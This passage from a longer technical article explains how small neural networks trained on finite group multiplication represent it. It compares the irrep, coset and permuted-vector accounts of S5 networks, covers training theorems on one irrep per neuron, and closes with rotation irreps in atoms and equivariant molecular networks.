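Chughtai and colleagues focused on S₅, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects. Their network looks up a separate embedding for each of the two inputs, feeds both into 128 ReLU neurons, and outputs 120 logits. They trained it on 40% of the 14,400 possible input pairs. Like the networks for modular addition, it memorised its training pairs long before it generalised.

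S₅ has seven irreps, of dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The standard irrep is again the space whose coordinates the group permutes, minus the line on which all coordinates are equal, so it has dimension 4. The logits had a correlation of 0.77 with the character of the standard irrep, 0.51 with that of the sign irrep, and zero with the rest. Together the two characters explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Almost all of the variance in the embeddings lay in the 17 of 120 dimensions that belong to these two irreps.

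The neurons divided in the same way. Of the 128, 119 used only the standard irrep, seven used only the sign irrep, and two were always off. The sign neurons show how ReLUs can multiply. If x and y are the signs of a and b, then |x + y| − |x − y| = 2xy. Each absolute value takes two ReLU neurons, so the product takes four, and many of the trained networks had exactly four sign neurons.

For the standard irrep, Chughtai and colleagues removed parts of the neurons' activations and measured the loss. Removing the part that consists of entries of ρ(ab) raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, well above the 4.79 that uniform guessing would give. Removing the parts that depend on ρ(a) or ρ(b) alone, or removing the remainder, had no effect.

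These ablations are weaker evidence of matrix multiplication than they seem. By the Peter–Weyl theorem, every function on a finite group is a sum of matrix entries of its irreps. Any network that computes ab, by whatever method, therefore has activations with some component in the entries of ρ(ab), and removing that component will hurt performance. Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the matrices ρ(ab) from the neurons almost exactly, but they had first projected the activations onto the space spanned by those matrix entries. If the activations fill that space, a change of basis yields the exact entries. The informative results are that two of the seven irreps were enough and that each neuron used only one of them.

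Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven groups with two architectures, and in every case the irreps the network used explained at least 93% of the variance in the embeddings and output weights. But the choice of irreps varied with the random seed. In 50 runs on S₅, the sign and standard irreps appeared most often, the second four-dimensional irrep and the two five-dimensional ones less often, and the six-dimensional one never. The researchers had expected networks to prefer irreps of low dimension, but that preference does not explain why the two four-dimensional irreps appeared at different rates. They identify the features of these networks with irreps and conclude that the networks draw on one family of features, though which ones a given network uses depends partly on chance.

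### Composition by detecting cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained 128 networks of the same design on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the permutations of six objects. They noticed that each of a neuron's two inputs, one from each permutation, took only a few distinct values and was constant on the cosets of a subgroup.

The permutations that leave the object in place 1 where it is form a subgroup. The permutations that send this object to place 2 form one coset of the subgroup, and those that send it to place 3 form another. Both cosets come from multiplying the subgroup by a permutation on the same side. Multiplying on the other side gives different cosets, because the order of multiplication matters. One of these is the set of permutations that move the object in place 3 to place 1.

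Suppose a neuron has to detect whether ab sends object 1 to place 2. This happens exactly when b, which acts first, moves object 1 to the place from which a fills place 2. The neuron can compare the two places by giving places 1, 2 and 3 the values 1, 0 and −1 and subtracting the value for b from the value for a. In the example above, b leaves object 1 in place 1 and a fills place 2 from place 1, so the difference is 1 − 1 = 0 and ab sends object 1 to place 2.

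A ReLU neuron is active only for positive differences, so a second neuron has to cover the negative ones. Activity in either neuron indicates that ab does not send object 1 to place 2, and the output layer lowers the scores of all candidates that do. With n objects, there are n² pairs of object and place to check in this way, and the results together determine the permutation. For S₅, Stander and colleagues give the example values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.

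To identify the subgroup behind each neuron, they searched all 156 subgroups of S₅ and all 1,455 of S₆. For each subgroup, they added up the neuron's variances within the cosets and divided by its overall variance. For more than 99.2% of neurons this ratio was below 1 for some subgroup, and for the vast majority it was below 10⁻⁶. Removing the neurons that failed this test left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks for S₅.

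Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the networks store or multiply matrices, except for the sign irrep, whose matrices are single numbers. The output weights of neurons that detect the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81. For neurons that detect cosets of different but related subgroups, such as the subgroup that fixes place 1 and the one that fixes place 2, the correlation was about zero, even though these neurons often use the same irrep. The network therefore seems to combine neurons by coset.

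### Why counting cosets produces characters

The coset account also implies the correlation between logits and characters that Chughtai and colleagues give as their first piece of evidence. Suppose the output layer in effect counts how many objects a candidate c sends to the same place as ab does. In the three-object example, the right answer agrees with ab on all three objects, each swap agrees on exactly one, and the identity and the other rotation agree on none. Subtracting 1 from these counts gives 2, 0 and −1, which are the traces in the standard irrep.

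The match is exact for any number of objects. The permutations c and ab agree on as many objects as abc⁻¹ leaves in place. Each object left in place contributes a 1 to the diagonal of the permutation matrix of abc⁻¹, so the number of them is the trace of that matrix. The permutation representation splits into the standard irrep and the trivial representation, whose trace is always 1, so the count is the character of the standard irrep plus 1. Stander and colleagues prove a similar relation for every subgroup whose cosets give a permutation representation with only two irreducible parts.

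Most subgroups don't meet that condition. The subgroup of S₅ that rearranges the first three objects and the last two separately has 12 elements, and the function that marks its members is about 56% in the standard irrep and 44% in a five-dimensional one. A neuron that detects its cosets could mix the two irreps in any proportion, but each trained neuron uses only one. Stander and colleagues say they can't explain this. Chughtai and colleagues' account has the opposite gap, since it doesn't explain why a neuron should be constant on cosets.

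### Irreps that permute a few vectors

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) fills both gaps by observing that the networks learn a finite set of vectors that the matrices of an irrep permute among themselves. For three objects, these can be the vectors v₁, v₂ and v₃ from the centre of the triangle to its corners. For the standard irrep of S₅, they are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. In networks trained on the permutations of four objects, Wu and colleagues found vectors pointing to the corners of a tetrahedron.

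In their account there is one neuron for every pair of vectors vᵢ and vⱼ, and all these neurons share a direction t. The input to the neuron is

t · ρ(a⁻¹)vᵢ − t · ρ(b)vⱼ

and its output weight for the candidate c is −vᵢ · ρ(c)vⱼ.

For the triangle, ρ(a⁻¹)vᵢ is the corner from which a fills place i, and ρ(b)vⱼ is the corner to which b sends object j. This is the coset neuron from before. It compares the corners' positions along t, which are exactly 1, 0 and −1 when t = (1, 1/√3). The output weight is −1 if c sends object j to place i and ½ otherwise.

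Three of the nine neurons are active for the example's a and b. The neuron for object 2 and place 1 has the value 1, the one for object 2 and place 2 has the value 2, and the one for object 3 and place 2 has the value 1. The right answer has none of the placements that these neurons rule out, so its score is ½ × (1 + 2 + 1) = 2. The answer that swaps the objects in places 1 and 3 leaves object 2 in place 2, which the neuron with the value 2 rules out, so its score is ½ × (1 + 1) − 2 = −1.

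| Candidate c | Objects on which c agrees with ab | Trace | Score from the nine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 120° (right answer) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Identity | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Rotation by 240° | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Swap of 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Swap of 2 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Swap of 1 and 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The neurons produce the right answer without computing the trace. They give the three swaps different scores, whereas the trace is the same for all three and equals the average of those scores. The trace still explains 80% of the variance in the neurons' scores, so a correlation test would suggest that the network approximately computes traces. In Chughtai and colleagues' network, the characters left about 15% of the variance unexplained, close to the 20% here.

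Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input comes from such a set of vectors exactly when it uses a single irrep and is constant on cosets, the two properties in dispute. The values 3, 2 and 1 would work as well as 1, 0 and −1 for detecting a coset, but the added constant of 2 brings in a second irrep, the trivial one, which assigns 1 to every group element. The trace of ρ(g), as a function of g, uses a single irrep but is not constant on cosets. Every network that Wu and colleagues examined had both properties.

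The number of vectors also helps explain which irreps a network learns. The standard irrep of S₅ needs at least five vectors and hence 25 neurons. The second four-dimensional irrep needs ten vectors and 100 neurons, which would make it harder to learn even though its dimension is the same. The six-dimensional irrep needs 20 vectors and 400 neurons, and no network learned it. Wu and colleagues report that this ordering matches how often networks learned each irrep in Chughtai and colleagues' 50 runs.

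The shared direction t affects what counts as a unit. Symmetry alone determines only the isotypic component, which for the standard irrep of S₅ contains four copies of the irrep and has 16 dimensions. But if t is the same for all neurons, they depend on the permutation a only through the vector ρ(a)t, which has four coordinates, so the network uses a single copy. For three objects, the six vectors ρ(a)t are the corners of a regular hexagon in the plane. The permutations carry each vector vᵢ into all the others, so the reason for grouping these vectors is the same as for the seasons, though a defender of single directions could treat them as separate features.

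On this account, the neurons compute with an irrep by comparing vectors that it has transformed. They do not need to form the product ρ(a)ρ(b) entry by entry, which is what Chughtai and colleagues proposed they do. The score from this comparison depends on a, b and c only through the group element a⁻¹cb⁻¹, so the computation still respects the group structure.

### Turning explanations into proofs

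Stander and colleagues tested their coset account by intervening on the networks, for example by swapping the two embeddings or reversing their signs. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks for addition modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are the trivial one and the whole group, so the coset account cannot apply unless one admits the approximate cosets of McCracken and colleagues.

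| Intervention | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU by the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The results are nearly the same, so they cannot show that the networks for S₅ use cosets. Stander and colleagues had found the last intervention especially telling because it lowered the loss, which they thought only the coset account could explain. Wu and colleagues explain the lower loss differently. ReLU(x) is the average of x and |x|, and in their circuit the contributions from x cancel over all the pairs of vectors, so using |x| alone just doubles the scores.

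They propose a stricter test, which is to use an explanation to prove that the network is accurate. A good explanation should give a shorter proof than running the network on all 14,400 pairs, which always works but requires no understanding. Their method first builds an idealised network that fits the explanation exactly. It then calculates the margin by which the idealised network's logit for the right answer exceeds the others, and bounds how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones. The real network must be right on every pair where the margin is larger than the difference.

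The idealised network built from permuted vectors treats all pairs alike, so one run is enough to find how strongly it favours the right answer. The coset account does not specify the values that a neuron assigns to different cosets, or most of the output weights, so the proof has to assume the worst case for them.

Wu and colleagues applied both proofs to 100 networks trained on S₅. Running a network on every input pair took 2.20 seconds on average and confirmed 100% accuracy. The proof from permuted vectors took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an accuracy of 50.4% on average. It guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks and nothing for about half. The proof from cosets guaranteed nothing for any network. Wu and colleagues also could not get a useful guarantee from Chughtai and colleagues' account, which does not specify how the ReLU neurons multiply matrices.

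Many of the networks without a guarantee visibly departed from the account, either because the direction t varied between neurons or because neurons for some pairs of vectors were missing. Excluding these networks raised the average guarantee to 91.7%. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of their networks, and fewer for the even permutations of five objects, where 78% departed from the account. They also accept that a failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation, because their worst-case assumptions about cosets may have been stricter than necessary. The successful proofs are strong evidence for the computational claim in those networks, stronger than any ablation could provide, because they cover every input.

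### Two groups with the same characters

In June 2026, Brook tried to distinguish between the two original accounts with a different kind of experiment, comparing two groups with identical characters. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Brook describes the work as a first interpretability project and asks for feedback on the method.

Both groups have 104 elements. The dihedral group consists of the 52 rotations and 52 reflections of a regular polygon with 52 sides. The dicyclic group also contains 52 rotations, but it has an element of order four in place of each reflection, which has order two. Each group has four complex irreps of dimension one and 25 of dimension two, and their character tables are the same. All 25 two-dimensional irreps of the dihedral group can be written with real matrices, but 13 of those of the dicyclic group are quaternionic, which means that their traces are real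 but no choice of basis makes all their matrices real. The dihedral group also has 53 subgroups of two elements, while the dicyclic group has only one.

Brook trained a one-layer transformer on each group with 138 random seeds. It generalised in 129 runs on the dihedral group and 112 on the dicyclic group, where generalising also took about twice as long. In the dicyclic runs, the quaternionic irreps usually formed last, shortly before the network generalised. The reason for this timing is that all the other irreps of the dicyclic group assign the same matrix to an element and to its product with the half turn, so a network without a quaternionic irrep cannot distinguish these two elements.

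Brook trained probes to predict from the activations which coset of a subgroup contains ab. The probes often reached 100% accuracy, but so did predictions from only the irreps that the network used. Over the 105 seeds for which both groups generalised, the activations contained no coset information beyond that in the irreps. This counts against cosets as a separate mechanism, but it is also what we would expect from Wu and colleagues' account, in which the cosets come from the irreps. The probes also covered only normal subgroups, whose left and right cosets coincide. Stander and colleagues' networks mostly used subgroups that are not normal, and the reflection subgroups that most distinguish the dihedral group are not normal either.

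A sharper test would be to examine single neurons in the dicyclic networks. In 12 of the 13 quaternionic irreps, only the identity fixes any nonzero vector. A neuron that used only one of these irreps could not be constant on the cosets of any subgroup with more than one element, so it would have the property Chughtai and colleagues describe but not the one Stander and colleagues describe.

Brook also compared how well the logits fit the entries of ρ(abc⁻¹) with how well they fit its trace. The full matrices explained an additional 0.063 of the variance for the dihedral group and 0.038 for the dicyclic group. Brook had predicted a larger gap for the dicyclic group, because real matrices contain fewer independent numbers, and has no explanation for the result. *Irreducible representations versus cosets*, which Brook wrote under the name Stefanou, reported a smaller run with gaps of 0.074 and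 0.055, a difference that was not statistically significant. The difference was significant in the larger run (p = 0.0019), but not after Brook dropped the ten dihedral seeds with the largest gaps.

Neither number shows that the networks multiply matrices. If a network scored candidates exactly as Chughtai and colleagues propose, the trace would explain everything and the gap would be zero. Brook also acknowledges that the probes and the gap are only correlational. The difference in learning is the firmest result, and it reappeared in a fully connected network, which took about three times as long on the dicyclic group as on the dihedral group. It may still depend on network size, because in a few runs a transformer four times as wide generalised about equally fast on both groups.

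## What is proved about training on any finite group

In the experiments on permutations, each neuron settled on one irrep, and Stander and colleagues could not explain why. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (June 2026), He, Wang and colleagues proved that training a simplified kind of network drives each neuron to a single irrep, whichever finite group the network learns.

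### One irrep per neuron

The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron has three lists of weights, x, y and z, each with one number per group element. For inputs a and b, the neuron computes (x(a) + y(b))² and adds z(c) times this value to the logit of each candidate c. The inputs are one-hot, and the network trains on the complete multiplication table.

Training has two stages. In the first, the three lists keep a fixed norm and change only their direction, while a small constant factor scales down each neuron's output. In the second, the directions stay fixed and only the factors change.

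To state the theorem, He and colleagues take the Fourier transform of the weights. For an irrep ρ of dimension d, the Fourier coefficient of the list x is the d × d matrix

X = (1/|G|) Σ x(g) ρ(g⁻¹),

where the sum runs over all |G| elements g of the group. The lists y and z have coefficients Y and Z. For the permutations of three objects, X consists of two single numbers and a 2 × 2 matrix, which makes six numbers in all, as many as the list x contains.

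With probability one over the random initial weights, the following holds as the first stage continues:

1. All coefficients of a neuron tend to zero except those of one nontrivial irrep and its complex conjugate.
2. The remaining matrices X, Y and Z have rank one.
3. The matrices align across layers, so that Z is a positive multiple of YX, and similar relations give X and Y from the other two.

The conjugate appears because the weights are real, just as the plane of the seasons needed both of its complex lines. For an irrep with real matrices, the theorem says that there are three vectors p, q and t such that, up to constant factors,

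x(a) = p · ρ(a)t,  y(b) = t · ρ(b)q,  z(c) = p · ρ(c)q.

The neuron transforms the vector t by ρ(a) and measures the result along p, then transforms q by ρ(b) and measures the result along t. In a commutative group the coefficients are single complex numbers, so the rank condition holds automatically. Alignment then means that the phase of z is the sum of the phases of x and y.

He, Wang and colleagues tested the theorem on a group of 21 elements in the companion article *Neural Networks Provably Learn Group Representations* (2026). Each element multiplies a number modulo 7 by 1, 2 or 4 and then adds a constant, so the order of composition matters. The group has three complex irreps of dimension one and two of dimension three. A network with 512 neurons learned all 441 products. In the surviving matrices, the ratio of the second-largest to the largest singular value fell from near 1 to near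 0, so these matrices ended close to rank one.

### Why training concentrates the weights

While the outputs are small, the network assigns nearly equal probability to every answer, and the neurons barely influence one another. Training then increases each neuron's own energy, which is the sum of d · tr(Z*YX) over all nontrivial irreps, where Z* is the conjugate transpose of Z. Up to a constant factor, this energy is the average amount by which the neuron raises the correct answer's logit above the mean logit.

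The energy multiplies three coefficients, and each list has a fixed length that is divided among the irreps. Suppose a neuron's weights are split equally between two irreps of the same dimension. Every coefficient is then 1/√2 of its full value, so each product of three is about 0.35 of its full value, and the two products add up to 0.71. Putting all the weight into one irrep gives 1. The same arithmetic applies within a matrix, where two equal singular values give 0.71 and a single one gives 1, so the energy is also higher when the matrix has rank one.

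This calculation locates the peaks of the energy, but a neuron could stop at other equilibria, so He and colleagues classify them all. A neuron can reach the equilibria with negative energy, and some of those with zero energy, only if its three lists start with exactly equal strengths in every irrep, which has probability zero. The other unwanted equilibria are strict saddles, where the energy rises in at least one direction. For example, a neuron balanced exactly between two irreps is at a strict saddle, and any slight advantage for either irrep grows. He and colleagues prove that the set of starting points that lead to strict saddles has zero volume. The only equilibria left are those with one irrep, up to conjugation, and aligned matrices of rank one.

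### How neurons vote in a commutative group

For commutative groups, He and colleagues also describe how a neuron selects its irrep. If the phases are already aligned and at each frequency the lists have the same strength r, then r changes, up to constants, at the rate r² − Er, where E is the neuron's energy. Its proportional growth rate is therefore r − E, which is highest for the strongest frequency. For example, if two frequencies start with strengths of 0.5 and 0.4, their ratio rises from 1.25. The frequency that starts strongest eventually suppresses all the others.

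He and colleagues call this a lottery because the winning frequency depends on the random initialization. They prove that the other frequencies decay exponentially fast, but only when the phases start out aligned. A separate result shows that the phases align exponentially fast once a neuron has a single frequency. In ordinary training both processes happen at once, so the proof that the initially strongest irrep wins covers only a simplified initialization.

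Across many neurons, every frequency is equally likely to win and the phases spread evenly around the circle. A neuron with phase φ and angle w has the weights cos(wa + φ), cos(wb + φ) and cos(wc + 2φ). Its contribution to the logit of c depends on φ, but averaging over all phases leaves

¼ [2 cos w(a+b−c) + cos w(2a−c) + cos w(2b−c)].

The first term has its maximum at the right answer, while the other two, which come from squaring x(a) and y(b), have their maxima at a + a and b + b. When the network adds up all the frequencies, the maxima reinforce one another and the rest cancels to a constant. For 5 + 4 on the seven-hour clock, this raises the score of the right answer, 2, by twice as much as the scores of 3 (from 5 + 5) and 1 (from 4 + 4). The right answer always scores highest, so the network is perfectly accurate once it has enough neurons.

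The second stage of training only widens this lead. The scale factor grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the training time, and the loss falls in inverse proportion to that time. For noncommutative groups, He and colleagues prove this assuming that the right answer is already ahead after the first stage. It was ahead in their experiment on a group with 21 elements, but they don't prove that it is in general.

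### A neuron holds a piece of an irrep

In the limit, a neuron never mixes unrelated irreps, so neurons can be classified by irrep. When an irrep ρ has dimension greater than one, a single neuron contains only part of it. For the first input a, that part is the number p · ρ(a)t, which is one entry of the matrix ρ(a) in a suitable basis. The group determines which irreps are available, and the random initialization determines the vectors p, q and t.

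Many neurons together can multiply the matrices. The entry of ρ(ab) in row i and column j is the sum of ρ(a)ᵢₖ ρ(b)ₖⱼ over all k. If p, t and q are the basis vectors numbered i, k and j, then x(a)y(b) is one term of this sum, and z(c) multiplies it by the corresponding entry of ρ(c). Adding over all i, j and k gives the trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹), the score that Chughtai and colleagues proposed. This sum has d³ products, and each product takes two squares, because (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy. The irrep therefore needs 2d³ neurons, which is 16 for the plane of the triangle and 128 for the standard irrep of S₅.

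The neurons that Wu and colleagues found have the same form, even though they use ReLUs. The permuted vectors vᵢ and vⱼ replace p and q, with a minus sign on y and z. But the theorem does not restrict p and q to a finite set of vectors that the group permutes. Rotating them does not change the energy, and a neuron with arbitrary vectors is generally not constant on the cosets of any subgroup with more than one element. The theorem therefore explains why a neuron uses one irrep, but not why the neurons for permutations detect cosets.

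It also does not guarantee that the neurons together cover a whole irrep. He et al. prove that frequencies and phases are evenly spread, but only for commutative groups, where a neuron with one frequency already contains the complex irrep and its conjugate. For larger irreps, someone who holds that features are single directions could still treat each neuron's vector as a separate feature. The argument for grouping these vectors is that they contribute terms to the same matrix product.

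### Margins and invariance

An earlier explanation describes the best possible network without considering the path of training. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) study the margin, which is the correct answer's score minus the highest score of any wrong answer, on the input where that difference is smallest. They fix the total size of the weights to compare networks fairly. As the penalty on large weights shrinks towards zero, the margin of the networks with the lowest possible penalised loss approaches the largest possible value.

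For addition modulo a prime p, they proved that every network with the largest margin has one frequency per neuron and uses all (p − 1)/2 frequencies. The proof applies to networks with squared activations and at least 4(p − 1) neurons. It expresses a neuron's average lead as a sum over frequencies of products of three Fourier coefficients, which is essentially the energy that training increases for each neuron in He and colleagues' analysis. The architecture alone doesn't force a network to learn waves, because a network with squared activations can also memorise the answers, as Edelman, Morwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Where Do Features Come From?*, an article for the Kempner Institute at Harvard.

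Morwani and colleagues extended the result to groups whose irreps are all real, if a certain weighted sum of the characters is negative for every element except the identity. The groups of permutations of up to five objects meet this condition. For S₅, the theorem requires 1,190 neurons and predicts that all six nontrivial irreps appear. For groups that fail the condition, each neuron still has one irrep, but only some of the irreps need to appear.

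The networks in the earlier sections did not use every irrep, contrary to the prediction. Nanda and colleagues' transformer relied on five of 56 frequencies, and no network of Chughtai and colleagues learned the six-dimensional irrep of S₅. Those networks had ReLUs and trainable embeddings. Morwani and colleagues trained networks with squared activations and their theorem's penalty, the sum of the cubes of the neurons' weight norms, and the margins approached the predicted values. In ReLU networks trained on addition modulo 71 with the usual penalty, the strongest frequency accounted for only about 90% of the power in a typical neuron's input weights.

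In *Harmonics of Learning*, Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023) derive irreps from invariance, without analysing training. They consider networks whose output stays the same when a group transforms the input, such as an image classifier that gives a rotated image the same label. They assume the function a network computes determines its weights, up to a unitary change of basis (the complex counterpart of a rotation) in each neuron.

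Cyclically shifting the input has the same effect as shifting the weights the other way. Since the output doesn't change, each neuron's shifted weights must equal its original weights times a complex number λ of absolute value 1. So W(g + 1) = λW(g), which gives W(g) = λᵍW(0). Shifting n times restores the original weights, so λⁿ = 1 and W is a Fourier wave. For other groups, the same reasoning produces irreps with larger matrices. Marchetti and colleagues also prove that one can recover the group's multiplication table from the weights of a network that is only approximately invariant, if the weights are nearly orthonormal.

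In the model of Marchetti and colleagues, each neuron holds a whole irrep, largely because they give it matrix-valued weights and assume that these weights span the full space of matrices. The neurons studied by He and colleagues have ordinary real weights, and each keeps only a rank-one piece of an irrep. Whether the unit of a network is an entire irrep can therefore depend on how its designer defines a neuron.

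### Longer products

Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, studied networks that multiply k group elements at once. They encode the group by a list of numbers that each element permutes, with one-hot inputs as a special case. When the initial weights are tiny, a network with one hidden layer learns one irrep at a time, with a sudden drop in the loss for each. The next irrep is the one with the largest value of

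Sᵏ⁺¹ / (Cd)^((k−1)/2),

where S measures how strongly the irrep is present in the encoding, and C is 1 for irreps that equal their own conjugate and 2 for the rest. The data's encoding can therefore change the order of learning even when the group stays the same.

If S is the same for all irreps, the network learns low-dimensional ones first. With two elements, a four-dimensional irrep has half the value of a one-dimensional one, and with five elements it has a sixteenth. Marchetti and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier experiments, which used only two elements, did not clearly show the preference for low dimensions. Their derivation assumes that neurons that have settled on an irrep stay on it while the loss drops.

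A network with one hidden layer needs a width that grows exponentially with k. For numbers modulo 113, the construction uses 336 neurons to add two numbers and 5,376 to add five. A recurrent network, which takes in one element at a time, can do this with a width that does not depend on k. Marchetti and colleagues constructed suitable weights but did not prove that training finds them. They also trained recurrent networks on pairs of cyclic groups, and the matrix that carries information from one step to the next became approximately block diagonal, with one block per irrep. This is some evidence that later steps of a computation also keep the irreps separate.

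### How far the theorems reach

The network that He and colleagues study is trained on every product, so their theorem cannot explain how a network generalises to products left out of training. They list grokking as an open problem. The theorem also does not cover weight decay or other regularisation, and Nanda and colleagues' network needed regularisation to generalise.

The small-output approximation is a milder restriction. The theorem describes the limit of infinite time, but the approximation stays close to the real network only for a limited time. A smaller scale factor slows both the learning and the growth of the error, and it makes the error smaller at each step of the learning. With a small enough factor, the real network should therefore get close to the predicted pattern before the approximation fails, though it is not guaranteed to stay there if the first stage continues.

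The voting result requires a commutative group in which no irrep except the trivial one equals its own conjugate, which means a group with an odd number of elements. It covers the seven days of the week but not the twelve months, because the irrep that alternates between 1 and −1 from month to month is its own conjugate.

He and colleagues state their theorem for all finite groups, but the rank-one part cannot hold for quaternionic irreps such as those of the dicyclic group in Brook's experiment. In a suitable basis, the 2 × 2 matrices of these irreps have the form [α, β; −β̄, ᾱ], where the bar marks the complex conjugate. Any sum of them with real coefficients has the same form, and its determinant |α|² + |β|² is zero only if the matrix is zero. A neuron's weights are real, so its coefficient in such an irrep is a sum of this kind and must be either zero or a 2 × 2 matrix of rank two.

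### Which irreps training selects

Levine poses the selection of irreps as an open problem for mathematicians, labeled MAIS-05. The setting is a finite group and a network with one hidden layer of a given width. The initial weights are Gaussian, and training follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with weight decay. The irreps visible in the trained network's outputs vary with the random seed, and the problem is to find the probability of each possible set of irreps as a function of the width and the strength of the decay. Levine asks because two networks can fit the training data equally well but behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, depending on which solution training reached.

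For commutative groups of odd order and without weight decay, He and colleagues' results come close to answering which frequencies a network learns. While outputs are small, each neuron's frequency is independent of the others', and all frequencies are equally likely. With 512 neurons and addition modulo 113, more than 99% of runs would therefore contain all 56 frequencies. If trained networks favor a few frequencies, the cause must be something this model leaves out.

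Only partial results exist for noncommutative groups. In He and colleagues' simulations for the permutations of four objects, more neurons settled on irreps of higher dimension, although the highest energy a neuron can reach falls as the dimension rises. This is probably because an irrep of dimension d accounts for d² of the |G| dimensions of a random list of weights, so larger irreps start out stronger. The result is compatible with the order that Marchetti and colleagues derive, because the setups differ. Marchetti and colleagues start neurons with tiny weights and study which grow first, whereas He and colleagues keep all weights at a fixed length and count how many neurons end up on each irrep.

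Neither theory explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned the standard irrep of S₅ more often than the other four-dimensional irrep. Both irreps have real matrices of the same size, so swapping a neuron's coefficients for the two irreps does not change He and colleagues' energy. The swap also turns each random initialization into an equally likely one, so their model must select the two irreps equally often. Marchetti and colleagues' formula also gives both irreps the same value when the inputs are one-hot. The preference probably depends on the ReLUs, since Wu and colleagues' ReLU circuits need fewer neurons for the standard irrep.

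## Atoms, and networks for molecules built from irreps

The groups so far were finite, and the networks had to learn their structure from one-hot inputs. Rotations of three-dimensional space form an infinite group, but it is compact, so its representations still split into irreps. Physicists have used these irreps to describe atoms since the 1920s, and some neural networks for molecules are now built from them. Atoms and these networks are the strongest cases for treating irreps as units, but they depend on conditions that most trained networks do not meet.

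### Three orbitals with one energy

Quantum mechanics describes an electron's state by a wave function, which assigns a complex number to every point in space. Sums and multiples of wave functions are also wave functions, so they form a vector space. A state ψ with a definite energy E satisfies Hψ = Eψ, where the Hamiltonian H is a linear map that depends on the forces acting on the electron.

The p orbitals of an atom are three such states. Each is one coordinate times the same function f of the distance r from the nucleus:

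p_x = x f(r),  p_y = y f(r),  p_z = z f(r).

Rotations mix the three p orbitals. For example, rotating p_z by an angle θ about the y-axis gives cos θ · p_z + sin θ · p_x.

An isolated atom has no preferred direction, so its Hamiltonian H commutes with every rotation R. If Hψ = Eψ, then H(Rψ) = R(Hψ) = E(Rψ), so the rotated state has the same energy. Since rotations turn p_z into p_x and p_y, all three orbitals share one energy. The choice of axes is arbitrary, since p orbitals along any other three perpendicular axes span the same space. The unit is this whole three-dimensional space, which is an irrep of the rotations.

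A magnetic field along the z-axis changes this, because only the rotations about that axis remain symmetries. These rotations commute, so their complex irreps are one-dimensional, and the space splits into three one-dimensional subspaces, spanned by p_z, p_x + ip_y and p_x − ip_y, each with its own energy. If we ignore the electron's spin, a field of one tesla leaves the energy of p_z unchanged and shifts the other two by about 0.00006 electronvolts, one up and one down. A single spectral line can then become three, a kind of splitting that Pieter Zeeman first observed in 1896.

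A second atom on the z-axis also singles out that axis, but unlike the field, it preserves the symmetry under reflections in planes that contain the axis. These reflections exchange the lines through p_x + ip_y and p_x − ip_y, so the two states still have the same energy, and only p_z separates from them. The same three orbitals can therefore form one, two or three units, depending on what surrounds the atom.

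In 1939, Eugene Wigner applied this reasoning to the symmetries of spacetime, which are the translations in space and time, the rotations, and the changes from one constant velocity to another. In his classification, the possible states of an elementary particle form an irrep of this group. Mass and spin label the irreps of particles with mass. An electron has spin ½ and two independent states at rest, but its irrep has infinitely many dimensions because the electron can have any momentum. Mass and spin do not identify a particle completely, since an electron and a positron have the same values of both but differ in charge, which these symmetries do not determine.

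Irreps work so well here partly because physicists know the symmetry in advance. They can test whether an isolated atom has a preferred direction before choosing a description of its states. The Hamiltonian H is also linear, so by Schur's lemma it multiplies every state in an irrep that occurs only once by the same number. An atom has many sets of p orbitals (2p, 3p and so on), which are copies of one irrep. Symmetry alone does not determine how to divide their sum into copies, but H does, because the copies have different energies. A trained network has nonlinear layers and no Hamiltonian to separate the copies, and for most tasks nobody can name the symmetry group in advance.

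### One layer of a rotation-equivariant network

Networks for molecules take the positions and chemical elements of atoms and predict properties that would otherwise require a slow quantum-mechanical calculation. We know before training how rotating a molecule affects these properties. The energy stays the same, so it is a scalar, while the force on each atom is a vector that rotates with the molecule.

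In *Tensor field networks*, Thomas, Kearnes and colleagues (2018) applied this knowledge to every layer as well as to the output. They divided each atom's activations into irreps of the rotations in advance. The irrep of degree ℓ has 2ℓ + 1 dimensions. Degree 0 is a scalar, degree 1 is a vector, and degree 2 corresponds to symmetric 3 × 3 matrices whose diagonal entries sum to zero.

The software library e3nn, which many later networks use, has a notation for such types. Its guide *Irreducible representations* gives the example "7x0e + 3x0o + 5x1o + 5x2o", which means seven scalars, three pseudoscalars, five vectors and five irreps of degree 2, or 7 + 3 + 15 + 25 = 50 numbers. The letters e (even) and o (odd) show whether an irrep's numbers stay the same or change sign when every direction reverses. For example, a scalar stays the same and a pseudoscalar changes sign.

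A layer updates an atom by collecting information from its neighbours. It represents the direction to each neighbour with spherical harmonics, which are functions on the sphere. The harmonic of degree 0 is constant. Up to constant factors, the three of degree 1 are the coordinates x, y and z of the unit vector towards the neighbour, and the five of degree 2 are xy, yz, xz, x² − y² and 3z² − 1. The degree 1 harmonics are also the angular parts of the p orbitals. When the molecule rotates, the values of degree ℓ mix only with one another, through the matrix of the irrep of degree ℓ.

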